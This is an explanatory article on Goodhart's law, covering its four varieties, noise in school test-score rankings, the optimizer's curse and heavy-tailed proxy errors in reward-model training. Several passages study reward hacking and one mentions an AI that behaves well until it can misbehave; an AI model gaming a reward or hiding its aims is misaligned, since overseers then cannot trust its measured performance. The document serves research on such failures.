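# Which varieties of Goodhart's law shrink as measurement improves

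## Goodhart's law, its four varieties and what improving a measure can mean

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. It now comes up wherever people use a number to guide decisions, including in central banks, schools and the training of AI systems. Whether better measurement fixes the problem depends on why the measure stopped tracking the goal, which can happen in at least four ways.

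### From monetary policy to a general rule

Goodhart describes the law's origin in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by the money supply to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to pick the count whose relationship with nominal incomes had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain part of this, but the breakdowns looked worst for the counts that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He writes that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation.

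The banks chose the best-fitting measure they had, but it stopped fitting well after they began using it as a target.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version spreads more easily than Goodhart's, but it doesn't explain why the measure fails, which anyone trying to repair a measure needs to know.

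Let G be the goal, which someone wants but usually cannot observe directly, and let M be the proxy, the measure they optimize instead. The discrepancy is the difference between the two, so M = G + discrepancy. Both must be on the same scale for this difference to make sense. For example, if a basketball club wants skilled players but picks them by height, G is a player's actual skill and M is the skill the club would predict from the player's height.

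### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) and illustrated them with basketball and height. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail.

In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for lucky errors. If M is G plus random noise, a candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large error in their favour. This happens even if the noise is unbiased. Height helps in basketball, for example, but so do many other things. Garrabrant noted that the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and that a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. Garrabrant calls this variety by far the most benign, but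 also the hardest to avoid, because it occurs with any inexact proxy.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization reaches conditions where the observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. What a club has learned about height and skill from ordinary players does not apply to Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Sometimes the proxy was always a simplification, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Sometimes the relation itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

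In *causal Goodhart*, somebody acts on the proxy, or on something linked to it, and the goal does not move as the correlation suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several patterns by where in the causal chain the intervention falls. In Garrabrant's example, height is the goal and basketball ability is the proxy. A person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. If height is instead the proxy for ability, as before, an example is a club that puts lifts in its players' shoes. By the test in Garrabrant's post, the problem disappears if one selects cases where M is already high instead of raising M. For example, a club can improve its team by recruiting tall people, even though shoe lifts do not help.

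*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second agent with different aims who exploits the use of the proxy. For example, aspiring players lie about their height. The adversarial variety differs from the causal one in who acts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's case of a teacher who alters test scores, the failure is causal if the teacher is the one using the scores to guide decisions, and adversarial if the teacher answers to someone else who does.

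Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, list the four varieties roughly in the order they appear as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A trial with weak optimization may therefore show only the regressional variety, which is the mildest.

Garrabrant suggests a remedy for each variety, but a more closely correlated proxy is the remedy only for the regressional one. The remedy for extremal failure is to stop short of the very highest scores. For causal failure, it is to check that M causes G before acting on M, or to select without intervening. Garrabrant suggests little against adversaries except keeping the measure secret, and doubts that this would work against a superintelligent one. Better measurement might still help with the last three varieties, because a measure can improve in several ways besides closer correlation.

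### What "better" can mean

Suppose the club asks applicants to write their height on a form, then uses a formula to predict their skill from the answer. The club could improve this process in at least four ways, but none would improve every part of it.

| What the club does | What improves | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Measures each applicant four times and averages | Precision: less random error in the reading | Thick soles; every skill unrelated to height |
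| Refits its formula to last season's players | Agreement with the goal on ordinary cases | Predictions for an eight-footer |
| Adds a shooting test | Coverage: the proxy takes in more of the goal | Random error in the height reading |
| Has its own doctor measure applicants barefoot | Tamper resistance: the reading is harder to change without changing the goal | Everything that height leaves out |

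Coverage also includes the range of conditions in which the proxy is accurate. The club could widen this range by studying players of very unusual build before it recruits any.

Eliminating one source of error may reduce the total error only slightly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that everything height leaves out makes the prediction miss a player's true skill with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that careless reading adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(100 + 4), or about 10.2 points. A perfect measuring instrument would reduce this to 10.0, an improvement of about 2 per cent.

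Averaging does not remove the error that thick soles add to a height measurement. This error is systematic, meaning that it depends on some property of the thing measured, so averaging four readings taken in the same shoes gives a more precise result that is still wrong. An optimizer can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

A prediction rule can be accurate on past cases and still be vulnerable to manipulation, even when the past data are free of errors. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a rule that is fitted to clean data and then used to judge people who alter their inputs at a known cost to themselves. The standard techniques they study, which shrink a rule's coefficients to stop it from fitting noise, give biased predictions under these conditions. For some kinds of cost, they derive a rule that manipulation does not spoil.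 They do this by evaluating each candidate set of coefficients on the data as people would have altered them in response to that set. This makes the rule account for manipulation without making any measurement more precise.

### Shortfall and harm

"The proxy failed" can mean two things, because the gap between the proxy M and the goal G can widen while G is still improving. In a *shortfall*, G improves, but by less than the rise in M would suggest. In *harm*, G gets worse as M keeps rising. A basketball club that recruits seven-footers has a shortfall if its team is decent but weaker than expected from the players' height. The club has harm if it goes on to recruit people so tall that they cannot walk unaided, and the team gets worse.

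Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, make a finer division. They select the cases where M exceeds a threshold and examine how G changes as the threshold rises. With no Goodhart effect, M stays correlated with G among the selected cases and G rises to its maximum. In the benign form, the correlation falls to zero but G still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the expected value of G stays below some ceiling lower than its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. The benign form is usually a shortfall, and the strong form is the most extreme harm. The weak form could be either, because G also stays below a ceiling if it rises and then falls partway back.

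In the benign form of Goodhart's law, a measure is barely correlated with the goal among the selected cases, but selecting on it still improves the goal. People over seven feet tall differ in height by only a few inches and differ a great deal in everything else, so among them height is a poor guide to who plays basketball best. They may still have been the right group to pick. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a version of this for a goal and a discrepancy that follow a joint normal distribution. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases always goes to zero, but the expected goal keeps rising, provided that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Strathern's sentence can therefore be literally true of a target that is still worth pursuing.

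In its textbook form, regressional Goodhart makes the goal rise less than the proxy suggests, but does not make it fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that if the goal and an independent noise term are both normally distributed, the expected goal must rise whenever the proxy does. A fall in the goal is therefore evidence that the noise has a different distribution or that another variety of Goodhart's law is at work. AI researchers often use a separate term, reward hacking, for such a fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as optimization that shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy while degrading the true objective. The survey also notes that high proxy scores do go with real quality early in training, so a system can improve before the harm begins.

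### How hard the proxy is pushed

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high proxy scores, and *best-of-n* selection is the simplest way to vary it. This method draws n candidates, scores each with M, and keeps the one with the highest score. At n = 1 there is no pressure. If the scores are normally distributed, the top score averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for n = 10 and about 3.2 for n = 1,000. When the method is applied to language models, the candidates are n answers to the same prompt from an unchanged language model, and M is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

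*Reinforcement learning* does change it. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model may give answers that it would hardly ever have given at the start.

*KL divergence* measures how far a trained model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows as the model gives more probability to outputs that were improbable before. For best-of-n, the exact formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. This gives about 6 units (called nats) for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

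Gao and colleagues advise against treating KL divergence as a universal measure of optimization pressure, because reinforcement learning in their experiments needed far more of it than best-of-n did for a comparable effect. A change in behaviour that doesn't affect the score increases the divergence without any optimization. KL divergence works well within a single method, but the proxy score gave them a closer match across methods.

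### Objections to the four categories

One complaint about the taxonomy is that its regressional variety is just ordinary measurement error, whereas Goodhart was talking about stable relationships that collapsed. When a club picks players by height, height remains as imperfect a guide to skill as it was before. The correlation is weaker among the very tall, but any correlation weakens over a narrow range.

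The complaint is historically correct. Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match the original discussion, and Garrabrant names the adversarial variety in his post as the main mechanism behind the original law. Dropping the regressional variety from an inquiry into better measurement would still be odd, because it is the variety that better measurement most clearly reduces.

The other complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. It covers both an applicant who lies on a form and an AI that behaves well until it has the power to misbehave. It is also defined by who acts, while the other varieties are defined by statistics or causes. Manheim and Garrabrant partly answer this by splitting the category into cases where the agent had its own aims from the start and cases where the regulator's incentive created the behaviour. An example of the second is the (possibly apocryphal)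 story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. They add that agents do damage through the other three mechanisms. A lie about height is an intervention on the reading, and an agent can also push a system into extreme states.

Mateusz's rival scheme, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, has no separate category for adversaries. It sorts failures by which part of a causal model the optimizer got wrong, and treats an adversary as one more reason why the world differs between the time of learning and the time of action. This is tidier, but it hides a practical difference, which is that an adversary may adapt to a better measure. An applicant who fails with one kind of lie may try another, while bad weather does not respond to a better gauge.

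The best defence of the taxonomy is that its varieties are mechanisms that "often occur together" and were never meant to sort cases into separate categories. A club that advertises for tall players may get, in one intake, some people whose height was overmeasured by chance, a few with growth disorders and several who lied. The taxonomy is still used in roughly this way. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it for the contrast between benign drift in a proxy and optimization that exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal.

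So naming the variety seldom settles whether a better measure will help. It is more useful to ask what improved (precision, agreement on ordinary cases, coverage or tamper resistance), how the gap between M and G changed, whether the remaining gap is a shortfall or a harm, and how more optimization affects it. A measure that seems fixed when used to pick the best of 10 options may still fail when used to pick the best of 60,000.

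## Ranking schools by test scores: divergence caused by random error

In 2001 California spent nearly $700 million on rewards for schools, and teachers at the schools whose test scores rose most could receive up to $25,000 each. By spring 2002 almost every US state judged schools by their pupils' test scores in some way. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) estimates how much of those scores was due to chance. Much of the error comes from which children happen to be in the fourth grade that year, rather than from cheating or unfamiliar conditions, which makes the case useful for studying regressional Goodhart.

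### How much of a score was chance

The median American elementary school had 69 pupils in each grade, so a few gifted or unruly children, or a dog barking in the car park on test day, could move its average. These chance shifts mattered because differences between schools made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in pupils' scores. For a school of median size with a middling score, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile.

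Kane and Staiger separated luck from lasting differences by following North Carolina's schools for several years. Luck does not carry over to the next year, while lasting differences fade slowly as teachers leave and curricula change. They measured average *gains*, the progress the same pupils had made since the end of the previous grade. In fourth-grade maths, the correlation between a school's gains one year apart was 0.41, and it fell by only about a fifth with each further year. Slow fading alone would have left a correlation of about 0.8 after the first year. They attributed the difference of 0.39, or 39 per cent of the variance, to chance.

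The share depended on the size of the school and on the measure:

| Fourth-grade maths measure | Chance share, smallest fifth of schools | Chance share, largest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27% | 13% |
| Average gain since the previous grade | 56% | 34% |
| Change from last year's fourth grade to this year's | over 80% | over 60% |

Some of this "chance" variation reflects real differences in learning, such as the damage a disruptive pupil does to a class. But the school has little control over such things and cannot repeat them, and a state that wants to find good schools needs to find differences that persist from year to year.

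The measures closest to what the states wanted were the least precise. Average scores are fairly steady, but much of that steadiness may come from the families who live nearby. Gains remove part of this influence by comparing pupils' scores with their own earlier scores, but schools differ much less in gains than in average scores. *Volatility in School Test Scores* (Kane and Staiger 2002), a companion paper, shows that switching from reading scores to reading gains cut the variance due to the sample of pupils to about two-fifths, but cut the differences between schools to about one-fifth. The share due to sampling therefore doubled, so a state that made this switch reduced a systematic error but made its measure less precise.

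### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

Random error is as likely to raise a school's score as to lower it, so schools with the noisiest scores should be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. In North Carolina, the smallest schools were. From 1997 the state honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains each year. Over four years, 27.7 per cent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, compared with 1.2 per cent of the largest tenth. The average gain in maths did not differ significantly with size, but its variance was more than four times as large among the smallest schools. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that got a team were among the smallest 40 per cent.

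Few schools won more than once. The 101 awards went to 90 schools, and none won every year. Kane and Staiger followed 35 of the winning elementary schools, whose fourth-grade gains were slightly below average both the year before the award and the year after. Kane told Education Week (2001), "we're picking out lucky and unlucky schools."

The same reversal made the assistance teams look more effective than they were. All 15 schools that received a team in 1997 were off the low-performing list a year later, and the state credited the teams. But schools that qualify by having a terrible year will usually do better the next year. Kane and Staiger found that scores at ten such elementary schools had improved only 55 per cent as much when compared with the year before the bad one as when compared with the bad year itself. The teams may still have helped, because some improvement remained.

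A badly designed rule can also turn unbiased noise into a bias against particular schools. To win one California award, a school had to meet a target for all its pupils and another for each sizeable racial, ethnic or disadvantaged group. Kane and Staiger compare this to tossing a coin for every group and paying only the schools that get heads each time. Among the smallest fifth of schools, 82 per cent of those with one group won, but only 47 per cent of those with four or more, even though the latter had improved slightly more overall. The extra targets made the measure cover more of what the state wanted, which was progress in every group, but they also made it depend on the scores of very small groups.

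### What pooling years and pupils did

The obvious fix is to average scores over several years. Kane and Staiger compared three ways of forecasting a school's 1998 results from earlier data. The first used only the 1997 score, and the second used the plain average for 1994 to 1997. The third was their own method, which they call filtering. It weighted each year by its reliability, used both reading and maths scores, and pulled every school's estimate towards the state average.

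For fifth-grade maths scores, adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, the 1997 score explained 19 per cent of the variation in 1998, the four-year average explained 29 per cent and the filter 41 per cent. Gains were much harder to forecast. Using the latest year's gain was less accurate than assuming every school was average, while the four-year average explained 9 per cent of the variation and the filter 16 per cent. Even a perfect forecast of the lasting part of the 1998 gains could have explained only about 55 per cent, because the gains contained so much random variation.

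Testing more pupils improved reliability unevenly. The largest fifth of North Carolina's schools tested nearly four times as many pupils per grade as the smallest fifth, and their gains were clearly more reliable. But when Kane and Staiger combined reading and maths and looked at changes from one year to the next, chance accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the largest schools and 79 per cent in the smallest. The variance due to chance was about two-thirds lower in the large schools, but the variance of their lasting changes was also less than half as great, so the share due to chance was only slightly lower.

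Pooling neighbouring grades can even make a school's score look more precise than it is. If a school happens to get a strong fourth-grade class, the same children raise its combined score again the next year as fifth graders, so the score looks steady even though it still reflects chance.

### The normal case

These results follow a general pattern, which is easiest to derive when all the variables are normally distributed. Let M = G + e, where G is a candidate's true value and e is random error independent of G. We measure G and e from their averages, so both have mean zero.

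To predict G from M, look for the multiple b that leaves a remainder, G − bM, with no correlation to M. The covariance of this remainder with M is Var(G) − b(Var(G) + Var(e)). Setting it to zero gives b = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)). When variables are jointly normal, zero correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the value of M. Therefore

E[G given M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

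The fraction is the share of the variance in readings that is real. For maths gains, it was 0.44 in the smallest fifth of North Carolina's schools and 0.66 in the largest. If a small school scores 10 points above average, its lasting performance should therefore be about 4.4 points above average, compared with about 6.6 for a large school with the same score. Gao and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that selection acts partly on the goal and partly on the noise, in proportion to their variances.

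Suppose someone measures 100 candidates whose true values have a variance of 1, and keeps the one with the highest reading. On average, that reading is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the readings is √(1 + noise variance), and averaging k independent readings divides the noise variance by k.

| Noise variance | Readings averaged per candidate | Winner's reading | Winner's true value | Shortfall |
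|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 0.025 |

Better measurement almost eliminates the shortfall here, and the winner has a higher true value. The returns diminish quickly, though. The first three extra readings add 0.47 to the winner's true value, and the next 96 add only 0.25.

Choosing from more candidates widens the shortfall, but slowly. The highest of n readings rises roughly as √(2 ln n) standard deviations. This approximation is too high for modest n (it gives 3.03 for 100 candidates), but its growth is about right. With a million candidates, the top reading averages about 4.86 standard deviations. At a noise variance of 0.25, the shortfall is then about 1.09, compared with 0.56 for 100 candidates, though it is 20 per cent of the winner's reading in both cases. Reducing it to 0.56 would require a noise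 variance of about 0.12, or roughly eight readings per candidate instead of four. To keep the shortfall fixed, precision must therefore rise with the number of candidates, but only slowly.

The winner's true value rises from 2.24 to about 4.35. In this model, the expected goal never falls as the proxy rises, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. This result depends on the error being independent of the goal. If better candidates tended to have more negative errors, the top of the fraction would become Var(G) plus a negative covariance, and a large enough covariance could make it negative. That cannot happen when the goal varies more than the error, which explains the condition that Majka and El-Mhamdi attach to their result. The result here also depends on the normal curve, since occasional very large errors can change the outcome.

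Even with well-behaved noise, repeated selection can do harm. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems in which a language model proposes changes, tests them and keeps whichever has the best measured gain. Suppose every proposal does the same small amount of damage. The loop will accept some that look like improvements by luck, so true performance will gradually fall even though each accepted change shows a gain. This is more likely with more proposals per round and less likely with more test items. The accepted change is worse than the version it replaced but no worse than the other proposals, so the formula still holds.

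### The optimizer's curse and its correction

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project turns out worse than its estimate on average, because the analyst picked it for its high estimate.

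The blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reproduces an example in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. The reduction is smaller than Smith and Winkler first thought, because a simulation error had made their numbers too small, as they report in their 2007 *Correction to* the paper. When the true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. It falls to 0.07 when they lie three standard deviations apart.

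Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst describes how widely true values are likely to vary. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to combine this with each estimate and its likely error, and ranks the options by the results. When true values and errors are normally distributed, this means multiplying each estimate's distance from the average by the fraction derived above. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*.

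Kane and Staiger's filter includes such a correction, and they tested how well it worked. The top tenth of schools by fifth-grade maths gains in 1997 led the rest by 0.453 standard deviations of pupils' scores. By 1999 their lead was 0.115. Some of that fall may have reflected real change, but the 1997 lead was a poor forecast of the 1999 lead. For the top tenth chosen by the filter from data up to 1997, the forecast lead was 0.180 and the actual lead was 0.160.

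Of the 90 schools the filter picked, 25 were not on the raw score's list of 90. In 1999 those 25 schools were 0.124 above average, while the 25 that only the raw score had picked were 0.022 below it. Not all of this improvement came from shrinkage, because the filter also used reading scores and earlier years.

If every school's score had been equally noisy, shrinkage would have multiplied them all by the same fraction, improving the forecast without changing the order of the list. But small schools' scores are noisier, so they shrink more. If a small school's gain is 10 points above average and a large school's is 8, the shrunken figures are about 4.4 and 5.3, and the large school moves ahead. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving language model prompts, uses the same correction. Precisely measured candidates keep most of their apparent gain, while noisy ones move most of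 the way back to the average.

A commenter on the blog post about beating the curse gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box is exact and reads 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. These nine labels vary little more than they would from the dice alone, which suggests that the boxes hold nearly equal amounts. Shrinking the 60 towards the nine-box average of 48.6 gives about 49, so the box marked 50 is the better choice. Each of the nine actually held 45 coins.

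An existing arrangement of known value needs no shrinkage, like the box with the exact label. Shrinking the estimates for the new options can therefore change the decision about whether to act at all, even when those options are equally noisy. In the self-improvement loop, the true average gain of the proposals is negative, and shrinking each measured gain towards that average would lead the system to reject them all.

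### Whether the effect can be avoided

Manheim and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart "cannot be avoided", while Demski and Garrabrant call it "the easiest form of Goodhart to beat" and use Bayes' rule to do so. The two statements conflict less than they appear to.

In the example of 100 candidates with one reading each, the winner's reading is 3.55 and its true value is 1.77. Demski and Garrabrant are right that shrinkage removes the predictable disappointment, since it lowers the forecast to 1.77. But perfect measurement would have found a candidate worth 2.51, and Manheim and Garrabrant are right that only more information can reduce this loss of 0.74. Andrew Gelman makes a similar distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he describes the curse as an over-optimistic forecast and not necessarily a bad decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections for randomized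 experiments and concludes that the right one depends on whether the experimenter wants to estimate the winner's value or pick the right winner.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that Bayes' rule may not improve the choice, but they give an unusual case in which it does, even though every candidate has the same kind of noise. True values have a standard deviation of 1, and each reading is equally likely to be exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. A reading of 9 almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a reading of −8 means 2, so the candidate with the lower reading is better. Normally distributed noise never causes this reversal between equally noisy candidates from the same population, because a higher reading always means a higher estimate.

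They add that the remedy is often too hard to calculate, and that its result is trustworthy only if the assumed range of possibilities includes something close to the truth. A model can fit past data very closely and still fail to meet this last condition, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves with a constructed example. Because schools give tests every year, Kane and Staiger could estimate the noise by seeing which differences disappeared. A company choosing one project has no such record and must guess how far to shrink its estimates.

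Even a long record of a school's scores reveals only the errors that change from year to year. It cannot show that the scores are always high because the pupils have well-educated parents or because the teachers coach them for the test.

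## Picking the top scorer when a few errors are very large

Suppose a basketball club copies applicants' heights from paper forms, and on one form in a thousand a typing error adds anything from an inch to several feet. With ten applicants, the one listed as tallest is probably tall. With 100,000, about a hundred heights are wrong, and the top of the list is mostly people of ordinary height with large typing errors. Having more applicants has made the club's choice worse, which cannot happen when errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal.

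Errors like these have a heavy tail: very large values are rare, but much more likely than under a normal curve. A normally distributed error lands more than five standard deviations above average about once in 3.5 million draws. An error from one of the power-law distributions used below does so about once in 250 draws. Under a *power law*, the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power, so doubling x always divides the chance by the same factor.

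Two sets of errors can have the same variance but very different tails. If both are independent of the goal, they give the proxy the same correlation with the goal, so the correlation alone is not enough to determine whether strict selection is safe.

### Why proxy and goal can become negatively correlated

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from M = G + discrepancy, with the discrepancy independent of the goal. They keep the top fraction of candidates by M and ask whether M and G are still correlated within that group. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when this correlation is near zero, so that pushing M further is useless, and *strong* when it is negative, so that pushing further does harm. (Majka and El-Mhamdi later redefined both words by what happens to the goal itself.)

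Take a goal that lies between 0 and 1, and a power-law error whose density is proportional to x^(−β), with β above 3. The correlation turns negative for the following reason:

1. The larger a power-law error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. An error of at least x averages x + x/(β − 2). With β = 3.5, an error of at least 3 averages 5, and an error of at least 6 averages 10.
2. A candidate with goal g passes a high threshold m only if its error is at least m − g. A worse candidate needs a larger error to pass.
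3. Among the candidates who pass, those with goal g therefore have an average M of m + (m − g)/(β − 2), which falls as g rises.

With a threshold of 3, for example, the worst candidates who pass have an average M of 5, while the best have an average of about 4.3. Ranking this group by M therefore tends to put the worse candidates first.

As the threshold rises, the average goal value of the selected candidates first climbs, then drops sharply, and finally returns to the average of the whole pool. At an extreme threshold, every candidate needs an enormous error to pass, and a goal value of 1 instead of 0 hardly reduces the error required. Selection therefore loses everything it had gained, but as long as the error is independent of the goal, the selected candidates are no worse on average than a random pick.

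Exponentially distributed errors are the borderline case. However large an error a candidate needs to reach a high threshold, the errors that are large enough exceed that size by the same average amount. Good and bad candidates therefore clear the threshold by the same average margin, so the correlation between score and goal among them is exactly zero, and the average goal value levels off as the threshold rises. With normally distributed errors, the average excess shrinks as the required error grows. Better candidates need smaller errors, so they clear the threshold by more on average, and the correlation stays positive but slowly declines.

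The result also depends on the goal's tail. If the goal also follows a power law and its tail is heavier than the error's, the highest scores come mostly from excellent candidates, and the correlation between score and goal among them approaches 1. If the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation turns negative, though in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example this happens only when selecting about the top 1 in 4 million.

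### How much selection a given correlation allows

Let ρ be the correlation between M and G in the whole pool, and let ε² = 1/ρ² − 1, the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest never keeping a smaller fraction of the pool than ε. When error and goal are both normal, they see little danger until the fraction kept falls below roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)).

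| Correlation in the whole pool | Smallest safe fraction, power-law errors | Smallest safe fraction, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | under 1 in 10^2000 |

Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 lets a selector be about six billion times as strict if errors are normally distributed, but only about 3.4 times as strict if they follow a power law.

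At the normal limit, the correlation among the selected candidates is still around 0.7, and stricter selection continues to raise the average goal. The power-law limit, by contrast, roughly marks where further selection starts to do harm. It is only approximate because the rule leaves out a factor that depends on β. Calculated directly from the model with a uniform goal and β = 3.5, the best fraction is about 10 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and about 3 per cent for 0.99. The rule gives fractions four or five times too large here, but it correctly predicts that the best fraction shrinks only in proportion to ε.

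We can repeat the calculation with the same goal distribution and change only the shape of the error distribution. The goal is uniform between 0 and 1, so a random pick averages 0.5. The correlation is 0.99 in both columns.

| Fraction kept | Average goal, power-law errors | Average goal, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 14% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Top 3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
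| Top 0.001% | 0.57 | 0.99 |

The two proxies would look equally good in a trial that kept the top 3 per cent. If only the top 1 in 100,000 were kept, the proxy with a few very large errors would be barely better than random selection, while the other would be nearly perfect.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar division for best-of-n selection with a bounded goal and independent errors. As n grows, the expected goal approaches its maximum if errors are normal, plateaus if they have exponential tails, and eventually returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. A higher correlation between the proxy and the goal changes how large n must be before the decline appears, but not which of these outcomes occurs.

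The decline can begin only when the number of candidates is too large to test in practice. A flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores has little effect on best-of-n until n is in the thousands. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, most of the heavy-tailed error distributions produced a clear decline at every correlation tried. The distribution with the mildest heavy tail produced none, although in theory one must eventually occur.

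### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. They hope that keeping the model close to its starting point will also keep it where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

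Their construction makes a few extreme outputs slightly more common. Suppose an answer has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t, for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5, and one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score of about 16.5 and a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above a million once in every 100,000 attempts, the average is still about 16.5, but the divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

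The KL divergence is so small because it depends on the logarithm of how much more likely the extreme answers have become. With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than the scores do, so raising the average takes less divergence when the extra probability goes to rarer answers with higher scores. With normally distributed scores of the same spread, an equal rise in the average would require at least 150 nats.

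A small KL divergence keeps the average of a light-tailed quantity near its starting value. So if the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy can rise without limit while the goal stays about where it began. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not whether training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely rise together, and the goal could then rise too. They consider catastrophic Goodhart likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

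They also prove, however, that if the error is independent of a goal that has no upper limit, and both are light-tailed, loosening the penalty raises the expected goal without limit. They find the same contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors when they replace the penalty with a cut-off and keep only outputs that score above it, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

One remedy is to cap the reward. This prevents runaway scores, but it can distort the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

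Another remedy is to change the penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. They measured progress towards the goal with a stronger reward model that they never used in training. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved away from its starting point. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which punishes large increases in the probability of particular outputs more severely, the score generally rose and then levelled off.

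Raising scores to a power in this way does not change their order. The proxy was therefore equally accurate at picking the better of two answers whether or not its scores were heavy-tailed, and best-of-n would have chosen the same answer from any given set. But reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the scores, so a standard accuracy test, which checks only their order, would have missed the problem.

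### Errors that depend on the goal

Most of these theorems assume that the size of an error is independent of the candidate's quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. In their benign case, where goal and error are jointly normal, dependence between the two changes how fast the goal rises but does not stop the rise.

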